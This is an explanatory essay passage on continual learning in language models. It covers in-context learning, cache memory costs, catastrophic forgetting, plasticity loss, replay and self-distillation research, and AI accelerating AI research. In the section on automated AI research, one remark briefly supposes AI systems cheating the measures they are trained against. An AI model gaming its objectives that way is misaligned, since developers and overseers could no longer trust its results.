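$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

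Here *d* is the length of each query and key, *a<sub>ti</sub>* is the share of the result that comes from token *i*, and *o<sub>t</sub>* is the result. Suppose the model has reached the month in a new invoice and there are only two earlier tokens. "March" from the last invoice has a match (the exponent in the formula) of 3, and an unrelated word has a match of 0. Then 95% of the result comes from "March".

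The frozen weights determine how the model computes queries, keys and values. The keys and values also depend on the text, so they differ from one accountant's conversation to the next. The software stores them in memory in the key-value cache, which holds the model's new knowledge during a conversation.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen the procedure. A coding model tries a fix, reads the error message and tries something else, and training favors the attempts that made good use of the error. In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that optimists accept that training is inefficient but say that what matters is how efficiently a model learns within a session, which they think has clearly been improving.

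Amodei made much the same case in Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He agreed that models need trillions of words and people don't, and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it "doesn't matter". He placed pretraining somewhere between human learning and human evolution because, unlike a baby's brain, a network starts from random weights. Once trained, he said, models are very good at learning and adapting within a context of a million tokens. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarizes his view as placing in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning. Amodei was already hopeful in August 2025, when he said publicly that Anthropic had some evidence about continual learning. Transformer contrasts that remark with Patel's description of continual learning as a "huge huge problem".

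### The same facts in context and in the weights

On some tests, learning from context works much better than changing the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught new facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, in two ways. They either put documents containing the facts in the context window or fine-tuned the model, that is, continued training its weights on the documents. They then asked questions whose answers followed from the documents but did not appear there. Many of the facts were about invented things, such as femps being more dangerous than glons, so the model couldn't know them from pretraining.

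In-context learning and fine-tuning differed most on reversed facts. The researchers used 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities, and for some celebrities the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the name out of four. The model was almost always right with the whole set in context, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to pick names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question was. The reversal curse that Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-4 is therefore largely a weakness of learning in the weights, and the same model can avoid it when the facts are in its context.

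The advantage was smaller in another test. The researchers built a larger body of knowledge covering 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and spread it over 2,200 short documents. Learning from context still worked better overall, but it hardly helped with categories for which the documents gave only the larger group they belonged to, leaving the model to infer everything else.

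Fine-tuning also improved a great deal when the researchers had a model read the documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then fine-tuned on these along with the originals. This matched learning from context and often beat it. So the study supports Amodei's belief that models learn well from context, but it also gives a way to move what they learn into the weights, which can't be done if the model is frozen.

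Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, now an old one, and mostly tested it on facts. A preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure gave similar results. For the largest sets of documents, they put only an eighth of the material in context, both because it was repetitive and because the model got worse as the context grew. A model may therefore also do worse when everything it needs to know for a job is put in its context.

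### Half a year in one window

Optimists suggest putting everything a new employee hears and reads in the first six months into the context window. At 40 hours a week for 26 weeks, that is 1,040 working hours. If the employee takes in about 2,000 words an hour, the total is 2.08 million words, or about 2.8 million tokens. Some models already accept 2 million tokens.

The memory needed is a bigger problem. Take a model with 80 layers. In each layer it stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, one pair for each of its 8 key-value heads, which work in parallel. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

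$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. These are the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta that Patel uses as his example. For 2.8 million tokens, the cache takes about 0.9 terabytes. The model's weights take only 0.14 terabytes. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is typical of the hardware from the same period, and the cache would fill twelve of them. One copy of the weights can also serve many customers at once, while every accountant needs a separate cache, so a thousand accountants would need 900 terabytes.

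Patel points out that Llama's training left about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token of text, while the cache holds about 35 million times as much per token. This difference is probably part of the reason a model can use an invoice rule after reading it once in context but needs many examples to learn it in training. It also helps explain why learning in context takes so much memory.

But most of the cache is redundant, and newer designs shrink it. The older design in the table is the same model with separate keys and values for each of its 64 query heads.

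| How the system keeps six months of text | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Older design, with 64 key-value heads | 7.3 terabytes |
| The example model, with 8 key-value heads | 0.9 terabytes |
| The same model, if only one layer in four keeps the full text | 0.23 terabytes |
| The compressed cache of DeepSeek's V3 model | 0.2 terabytes |
| Plain text on a disk | 12 megabytes |

DeepSeek's V3 stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers and computes the keys and values from it. Sparse attention instead reduces computation, because the model reads only part of the cache for each new token, though the whole cache may still have to be stored. Some designs replace attention in many layers with a fixed-size memory. The model then has to drop or compress older material as new text comes in, and designers again have to work out what it should forget.

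Amodei told Patel that the only thing blocking longer contexts is the cost of running the model. He seems to be right about storing text, since the 0.2 terabytes needed for an employee's work is affordable. But an accountant also looks at screens, and Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens. Video of everything the accountant sees in 1,040 hours would take about a billion tokens, or 340 terabytes in the example model.

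Having the text in memory doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. In the earlier example, "March" had one competitor and got 95% of the attention. With a thousand unrelated tokens that each have a match of 0, it would get 2%. To get back to 95%, its match would have to rise from 3 to nearly 10, or to nearly 18 with 2.8 million unrelated tokens. Real models have many heads and layers that learn to pick out what matters, so they don't fail this simply. But they have to pick more precisely as the text gets longer, and few training documents are millions of tokens long. Patel thought in June that models might be able to work with someone for a full week in one session by the end of 2027, which is still far short of six months.

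### What notes can carry over

The cache is normally discarded when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Saving notes is the obvious remedy, since storing six months of text on disk costs almost nothing.

Lampinen's blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes seriously the idea that a frozen model can learn enough from its context. He argues that researchers spent too long on catastrophic forgetting, which affects large pretrained models less, and that the harder problem is using what a model has already learned to help with future tasks. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts, for example, picks up the next one faster. Models often learn a new task well in context, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later work.

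Lampinen sees two ways forward. Notes, retrieval and occasional training on what the model has learned may be enough together, leaving mainly practical obstacles, such as the expense of updating weights separately for each user. Those costs should fall as smaller models become more capable. Alternatively, it may be a mistake to separate the context from the weights so sharply. Changes in the brain's connections last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no point where one kind of learning stops and another starts. Lampinen adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. For example, a model can produce new mathematics even if a mathematician would learn the field more efficiently.

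Notes also have the advantage that a new model can use them. Mowshowitz asks what would happen to learning on the fly when a new model replaces the old one every two months. Changes to one model's weights generally won't fit its successor, but the accountant's file about purchase-order numbers will work with any model that can read it.

Patel doubts that notes can teach skills. He imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next. However many students take a turn, none of them will play well. The comparison suits a skill that depends on practice, but it understates what a frozen model can do, because the model has practiced similar skills throughout its training. A rule about invoices, on the other hand, can be written in a sentence. Much office work falls between these two cases, including Patel's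 example of editing videos. In September, a sponsor's message on his podcast described an agent that suggests edits using a file of his preferences, but two months later he still said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor.

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared text notes with changes to the weights. They tried eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it worked through several sequences of tasks. Two methods changed only text. GEPA rewrote the model's instructions after reviewing its attempts, and ACE kept a playbook of advice. The other six changed the weights or added small trained parts.

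In one sequence, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each task. Rewriting the instructions quickly raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only one method, a form of self-distillation, finished with all three scores at or above their starting points. It trains the model on new examples while pulling it toward its own previous answers.

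The same method did badly when old facts became wrong. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and gave the model 500 changed facts at each step. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 on both changed and unchanged facts. Rewriting the instructions gave the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, but lowered the score on unchanged facts from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation lowered the score on unchanged facts from 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that changed the weights, reinforcement learning did best, with an average gain of 1.6 points on changed facts and no matching loss on unchanged ones.

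A third test asked whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. The researchers trained the model on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. The useful signal was weak and noisy. Reinforcement learning did poorly, and both kinds of notes did poorly at predicting later years. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, where guessing gives 50%, but by that point in training few later years were left to test.

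Harrington and colleagues conclude that notes alone are not enough in most of these situations, which may be too strong. The finance instructions failed because the biology stage overwrote them, and a system could have kept a separate file for each subject. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might also use its notes better than the one they tested, which had 8 billion weights and its reasoning mode switched off. The best method changed from test to test, which fits the idea that a system working in a real company would need several kinds of memory and doesn't favor changing the weights in general.

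### What the scores of frozen models measure

Models with frozen weights improved enormously during 2026. Whether this helps Amodei's case depends on how much each test gives a model to learn.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 give this reply a lot of support. The test consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to the foundation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. A model can't know the rules of a game it has never seen, and its weights don't change while it plays, so it must be learning in context.

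Some of the gain probably comes from practice. Developers could train on similar games once they knew what the test was like, and a model that has played thousands of puzzles starts the next one with good guesses. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that training on many tasks teaches a model to learn new ones, but it makes it harder to know how well the ability would carry over to something less like a puzzle, such as a firm's accounts. The 30-point difference between the two setups also comes from the software around the model, so a score on this test doesn't purely measure what the weights can do.

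The Remote Labor Index gives a model much less to learn. It consists of real freelance projects, and an AI's score is the share in which its work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A freelancer gets a brief, does the job and moves on to another client, so the test mainly measures skills the model already had, plus its ability to understand the brief. It doesn't test the kind of learning an employee does over months in a job. The result still counts against the view that a model can't do valuable work without learning on the job, because it can evidently do a growing share of the work that arrives in self-contained pieces.

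METR's time horizons are more mixed evidence. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A task that takes a person 27 hours usually involves discovering things along the way, such as which part of a program causes a fault, and the model has to remember and use them. But the horizon doesn't separate this learning from prior skill, since a model that already knew the answer to every programming problem would have a very long horizon without learning anything.

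It also provides little evidence about work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI to argue that real work is harder for models than METR's chart suggests. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. One would expect this if models mainly lack knowledge of the workplace, but also if real tasks are just vaguer than test tasks. In the second case, a model that learned continually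 might have the same trouble.

A better test would give a model the same kind of work for a long time and check whether it improves. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, complains in a talk on continual-learning benchmarks that researchers discuss how smart agents are but not how much they learn. His benchmarks test whether an agent gets more efficient at database queries with experience and how it performs when the underlying rules change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski and colleagues, 2026), listed in Branwen's *'continual learning' directory*, measures how coding agents get worse as they repeatedly extend their own programs.

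Harrington and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before it. An agent might have to create a label, rename it and then put the renamed label on a certain message, all in one conversation. On three-step chains, a playbook from earlier attempts raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained a smaller model on a stronger model's successful attempts. The smaller model completed 60% of single steps, 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

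They attribute the fall to the growing length of the record that the agent has to work from, but a constant success rate at each step would explain it more simply. An agent that succeeded at each step 74% of the time would complete about 41% of three-step chains, 22% of five-step chains and 5% of ten-step chains. The actual results are close to that, so they give little sign that the agent got worse during a chain. They also don't suggest that it got better, whereas a new employee probably would have improved after nine steps in the same program.

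### Byrnes's textbook

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that no amount of context can replace changes to the weights when the material is really new. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he considers a frozen model trained to copy a learner that changes its weights over millions of steps. Those changes turn the learner into a different system, and he considers it impossible in practice for the frozen model to reproduce their effect using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading.

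Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose a developer removed everything about it from the pretraining text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that went beyond the books. A person could learn to answer them in a few weeks or months, because the first chapters would change how they understood the later ones, until they could understand a sentence about eigenvectors at a glance.

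Byrnes argues that someone who already knows a subject has most of the work of understanding it stored in the brain's connections. A frozen model with a textbook in its context has to process the textbook again for each token it writes. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, so the model has to build each idea on the last before it runs out of layers.

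A commenter named Alex replied that the model can spread its work over several passes. It can write down a conclusion such as "a matrix is a way of transforming space", and when the lower layers process that sentence, they start from an idea that earlier passes needed many layers to reach. The sentence's keys and values stay in the cache, where Alex thinks they serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that its own lower layers can easily use.

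Byrnes answered that the model's notes only add more textbook material. Textbooks already contain sentences like those in the notes, and if a sentence could explain linear algebra to a model in a single pass, a good author would have written it. Another reader agreed about present models but wondered about a small design change that would let the lowest layer use the highest layer's output for the previous token. The weights would then only need to hold a method of learning, and the activations would hold the new ideas.

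Neither Byrnes nor Alex has a decisive experiment. Byrnes says nobody has tried the one he proposed, and Alex conceded that current models would probably fail it. Byrnes's other evidence is that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, that models struggle in unusual private codebases, and that they haven't come up with new conceptual frameworks in mathematics despite their achievements there. All of this fits his theory, but it also fits the weaker claim that in-context learning is good and needs to get better. The ARC-AGI-3 results rule out the most extreme version of his view, since models can learn and use rules they have never seen. But those rules are much shallower than linear algebra, where ideas build on one another in many layers. In Lampinen's study, too, context helped least when the model had to draw many conclusions from one fact about an unfamiliar category.

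Byrnes's argument about layers would apply to a model trained in any way, although the post's title refers to imitation. If this is right, reinforcement learning wouldn't make the first reply work. But the argument may not rule out Alex's other reply, that AI research might not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. The field already has well-developed concepts, and models learn them in pretraining.

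### Asking frozen models to find a better learner

Patel's change of mind relies on the possibility that a frozen model can learn enough from its context. Progress in mathematics persuaded him. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field. He quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields, but answers that models solved the problem without being able to do those things.

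He expects this kind of ability to be even more useful in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of proofs may disappoint them, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains better models. Researchers can test that by experiment, and a persistent AI that knows every neighboring field can try many combinations of existing ideas. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed.

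AI has already sped up AI research. Patel cites Anthropic's figures that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. He also relies on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that people were still in charge and mostly used the models as assistants. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

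Eleven days after the essay, Patel (2026) still held, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that models are worse than people at almost everything and that their weak learning abilities make them less productive. He said that one of the main ways people differ from current AI is that they master new video games quickly. The ARC-AGI-3 scores make that claim harder to defend, at least for small puzzle games. But his forecast doesn't depend on models already being general. He expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects the resulting systems to learn as people do.

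Cindy Wu, whose objections Patel discussed, wrote that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as pretraining loss. Others could be how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar game, or whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. This last test is similar to Byrnes's experiment but harder, so an automated researcher could in principle aim directly at the ability that Byrnes says is missing. The researcher would first need a practical version of the test, and METR found that models are weak at designing evaluations.

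In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models will become superhuman at the engineering in AI research within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If so, the main limit on progress will be a lack of good ideas, which is roughly what Sutskever meant by an age of research.

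In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said that a great deal depends on how far the best learner that could run on a chip is from today's transformers and reinforcement learning. If it is close, a search by millions of mediocre learners might well find it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that so far, when a new model comes out, people decide that it is AGI and then notice where its judgment is weak after about a month of using it. Beren Millidge, who runs the technical side of Zyphra, was asked why superintelligence might not have arrived by 2036. He thought the most likely technical reason was that models would do well on everything people turned into a benchmark but fail to generalize beyond it, with continual learning unsolved, though he considered this outcome unlikely.

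## Whether a trained network can keep learning in its weights

If notes and a long context window aren't enough for a model to keep learning after release, its weights will have to change. Developers already know how to change them, since fine-tuning is just more training. But a network usually gets worse at old tasks when it trains on new ones, and after enough training it may also get worse at learning.

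### Why new training damages old skills

Catastrophic forgetting can happen in a model with only three weights. Suppose the model gives every invoice a score, where +1 means "spell out the month" and −1 means "write the month as a number". One weight counts toward every invoice, and each of two firms, A and B, has one weight of its own:

$$s_A = w_{\text{shared}} + w_A, \qquad s_B = w_{\text{shared}} + w_B$$

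Firm A wants the month spelled out. Training starts with all the weights at zero and raises the two that affect A's score by 0.5 each, which brings the score to 1. Firm B comes next and wants the month as a number, which requires a score of -1. B's score is already 0.5 because it shares a weight with A, so it has to fall by 1.5. Training lowers the shared weight and B's own weight by 0.75 each. This corrects B's score but also lowers A's from 1 to 0.25.

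Training on B harms performance on A by changing the weight they share. The training program uses the gradient to determine how to change each weight, but the gradient is computed only from the loss on B's invoices, so it contains no information about the harm to A. The new data also contains no invoices from A that would pull the weight back. Yet the model had room for both rules, as the third row of this table shows.

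| Training | Shared weight | A's weight | B's weight | A's score (should be 1) | B's score (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then firm B only | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Then both firms together | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Then firm B, changing only B's weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 |

Sharing also has benefits. If firm B had wanted the month spelled out, the training on A would already have moved its score halfway to the right answer. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, treat transfer and forgetting as two outcomes of the same process. For a small step of size *η* on new data, the old loss changes by about

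$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where *g*<sub>old</sub> and *g*<sub>new</sub> are the gradients of the two losses. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive and the new training helps the old task. If they point in opposing directions, it hurts. Giving every task its own weights would prevent the harm, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it would also weaken the transfer.

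Larger models have more room to keep tasks separate. If each firm had nine weights of its own in addition to the shared one, learning B's rule would lower A's score only from 1 to 0.89. But the losses would still add up, and A's score would fall to 0.28 after the model learned the rules of ten new firms that all wanted numbers.

Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that size and pretraining have greatly reduced the problem in practice. Developers train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Lampinen also cites evidence that old knowledge often survives inside a network that seems to have lost it, and that retraining the output layers can recover it fairly easily. Likewise, in the example, A's weight is still 0.5 after training on B. But a few planned stages,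 which the developer can test and adjust, are easier to manage than the thousands of small updates a working assistant might need.

### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which the network becomes worse at learning new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder on average. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

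The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. The floor's friction never changed, so a changing environment wasn't the cause. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning almost never active, and its weights had grown steadily. In common designs, a unit that always outputs zero gets no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it.

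Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation to replace such units. The method trains the network in the usual way but also keeps a running measure of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here *h* is the unit's output and the *w<sub>k</sub>* are its outgoing weights. Every so often, the method picks the unit with the lowest *u*, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's answers at first. The method doesn't replace a new unit for a set number of updates, because the unit would otherwise have the lowest *u* straight away. In one experiment the method replaced about one of 512 units in a layer every 200 updates. That was enough to preserve plasticity throughout the picture tasks and to keep the simulated robot improving.

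These experiments don't support Sutton's claim that the ideas behind this method can solve catastrophic forgetting. Dohare and colleagues tested whether the network could learn the current task, and in another image experiment they kept training on the old classes so that forgetting wouldn't affect the results. The method might make forgetting worse in some cases. If a unit matters only for an old skill and stays inactive while the network learns a new one, its score falls below 1% of its former value within 500 updates, and the method may then replace it.

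The networks were also tiny compared with a language model. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again with the first. After each round, the researchers trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how fast its loss fell, and discarded it.

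At first the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each round, because the other languages helped. Every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The researchers fitted a formula to the point where this began:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

*P* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Under this formula, a model ten times larger lasts about 6.7 times longer. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. For a model with 32 billion weights, the size of Olmo 3, it gives about 32 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as Olmo 3 trained on.

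Larger networks still lose plasticity, but later, and the delay may be long enough for many purposes. The 32-trillion figure is an extrapolation to a model a hundred times larger than any in the experiment, and the formula fitted some of the smaller ones poorly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also describe the effect they measured as relatively small, but it appeared even when they mixed all eight languages from the start, as in ordinary pretraining.

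Their models already had layer normalization and weight decay, two standard features that Lampinen says can greatly reduce the problem. Stronger weight decay might help more. The researchers measured dormant units, growing weights and attention that was too narrow or too diffuse, but none fully explained when a model began to learn more slowly. It's therefore hard to predict whether replacing dormant units would be enough in a large language model.

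### Mixing in old data

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. In the three-weight model, replay leads to the row of the table where both firms' scores are right. Abbes and colleagues tested replay on a much larger scale by training models on 100 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of French, then German. In different runs, old text made up 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch.

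A model with 560 million weights ended with an average loss of about 3.3 on the three languages without replay and about 3.0 with 50% replay. That difference corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the correct token from about 3.7% to 5%. The researchers got about the same improvement by nearly doubling the model's size without replay. But for the same amount of new text, 25% replay increases the computing power needed for training by a third, and 50% replay doubles it. They concluded that 25% replay was a better use of computing power than a larger model, but that raising replay from 25% to 50% was not.

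The researchers also tried an addition called Reptile. After every 500 batches, it moves the weights only a tenth of the way from their old values to their new ones, which favors changes that help several batches. With Reptile and 50% replay, a model with 6 billion weights trained on three languages one after another averaged 77.1 on three tests of common sense and medical questions. A model trained on all three languages together averaged 72.6. The researchers hadn't expected the sequential model to score higher, and suggest that the order of the languages may have helped it.

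Replay works well for a developer that keeps its training data and updates a model a few times, but less well for an assistant that learns every day. If replayed data stays at 25% of each batch and the assistant has already learned a thousand jobs, each of those jobs gets an average of 0.025% of the batch. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object that a model has to rehearse more data as it gains experience. They add that current models go through so many rounds of training that it's hard to decide what to replay from each.

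### Changing fewer weights

Lin and colleagues instead leave most of the weights unchanged, as in the last row of the table. It is hard to identify which weights to change for the new fact. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which one layer looks up information in a pool of a million memory slots. Each token uses only 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups, but some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing those would damage the model's performance in general.

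To avoid them, the researchers borrowed a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words. The score of slot *i* is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where *c*(*i*) is how often the new text uses the slot, |*B*| is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and *b*(*i*) is how many of those batches use it. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the lookups in the new text. If one appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches, its score is zero. If the other appears in only nine, its score is about 0.046. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

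Researchers trained a model on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and checked how well it still answered questions from a different set. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, its score fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, the score fell by 71%. With sparse memory fine-tuning it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods.

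This is a strong result for isolated facts, though only in a small model. Memory capacity may become a problem over a longer period. At 500 slots per fact, a thousand facts could use up to half the pool, so a model that learned many thousands would have to reuse slots. The experiment also didn't test skills that take months to learn, which may depend on the slots the method protects.

Lin and colleagues built the memory into the model before pretraining, whereas *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models. It also reports fast learning with very little forgetting. With full fine-tuning in the same settings, the models learned little and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

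### Learning from the model's own answers

Another way to limit the damage is to choose training examples that are close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in its own words 39% of the time, and correctly in an expert's words 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on the expert's answer has to turn the 1% answer into the dominant one. Reinforcement learning samples the model's answers and makes all the correct ones more likely, so most correct answers stay in the model's own words.

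Researchers measure such a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Moving all the probability to the two correct answers, in their original proportions, gives a divergence of −ln 0.40, or 0.92. Moving it all to the expert's wording gives −ln 0.01, or 4.6. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it tends to find solutions close to the original model.

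Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, however, and developers often have only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using the model as its own teacher. For the accountant's invoices, one copy of the model would have a good sample invoice in its context window, and a second copy would write an invoice without the sample. Training would then move the second copy's probabilities, token by token, toward those of the first. The second copy learns from its own text, so the changes stay fairly small. Shenfeld and colleagues report that this method beat ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks, caused much less forgetting, and let one model learn several skills in sequence.

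Harrington and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, had more mixed results. Self-distillation preserved a sequence of skills better than the other methods they tested, but when they used it to replace outdated facts, it damaged the model's knowledge of facts that hadn't changed. Staying close to the old model seems to protect skills better than it protects individual facts.

The method also works only if the teacher can make good use of the sample invoice in its context window. Otherwise, there's nothing useful to move into the weights. Byrnes's objection about linear algebra would therefore apply here too, since a teacher that couldn't understand the textbook couldn't pass on its contents.

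### Weights that change during reading

All of these methods separate reading from training. Some designs combine them by giving the model a small set of fast weights that change with every token. The Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, for example, have layers of this type, called Gated DeltaNet, alongside ordinary attention. In simplified form, such a layer keeps a table of numbers *M* and updates it after each token:

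$$M \leftarrow M - \eta\,(Mk - v)\,k^{\top}$$

The key *k* and value *v* play the same roles as in attention. *Mk* is what the memory currently returns for that key, and the update moves that output toward *v*. The update is one step of gradient descent, taken while the model processes its input. The actual layer also has a gate that lets old content fade.

A fixed-size memory avoids a huge cache but reintroduces forgetting. Suppose the memory stores +1 under firm A's key, then −1 under firm B's key, which overlaps with A's by half, at a step size of 1. The value it returns for A falls from 1 to 0.25, the same as in the three-weight model.

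Test-time training extends this idea by taking gradient steps on a larger part of the network as it reads. Nested Learning, a Google research program from 2025, gives a model several memories that update at different speeds, so that slow ones can keep what fast ones lose. This is close to Lampinen's suggestion that the boundary between context and weights may be artificial. In ordinary use, though, fast weights reset with each conversation. To remember the accountant's rule on Tuesday, the system would have to save those weights or pass their contents to slower ones, which would raise the same questions about what to forget as any other method.

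### Models that edit themselves

In the methods so far, people decide what the training data looks like. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, lists the difficulty of learning from small, specialized collections of text after pretraining among the main limits of present systems. One response is to have the model write more text on the same subject. SEAL, a 2025 method from Adam Zweiger and colleagues, trains a model on data it produces itself, according to The Rio Times. Zhang and colleagues' overnight training, described in the first section, follows the same pattern. But a model that misunderstands a document will write bad training data about it, so the method needs some check on the result.

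Two experiments from November 2026 leave out training. In the first, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine the weights of much smaller models. Astra worked out from the weights alone that one network played the video game Pong, and it wrote the weights of a network that could play Go, according to the Hindustan Times. It also repaired a small language model by changing 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, The Rio Times reports.

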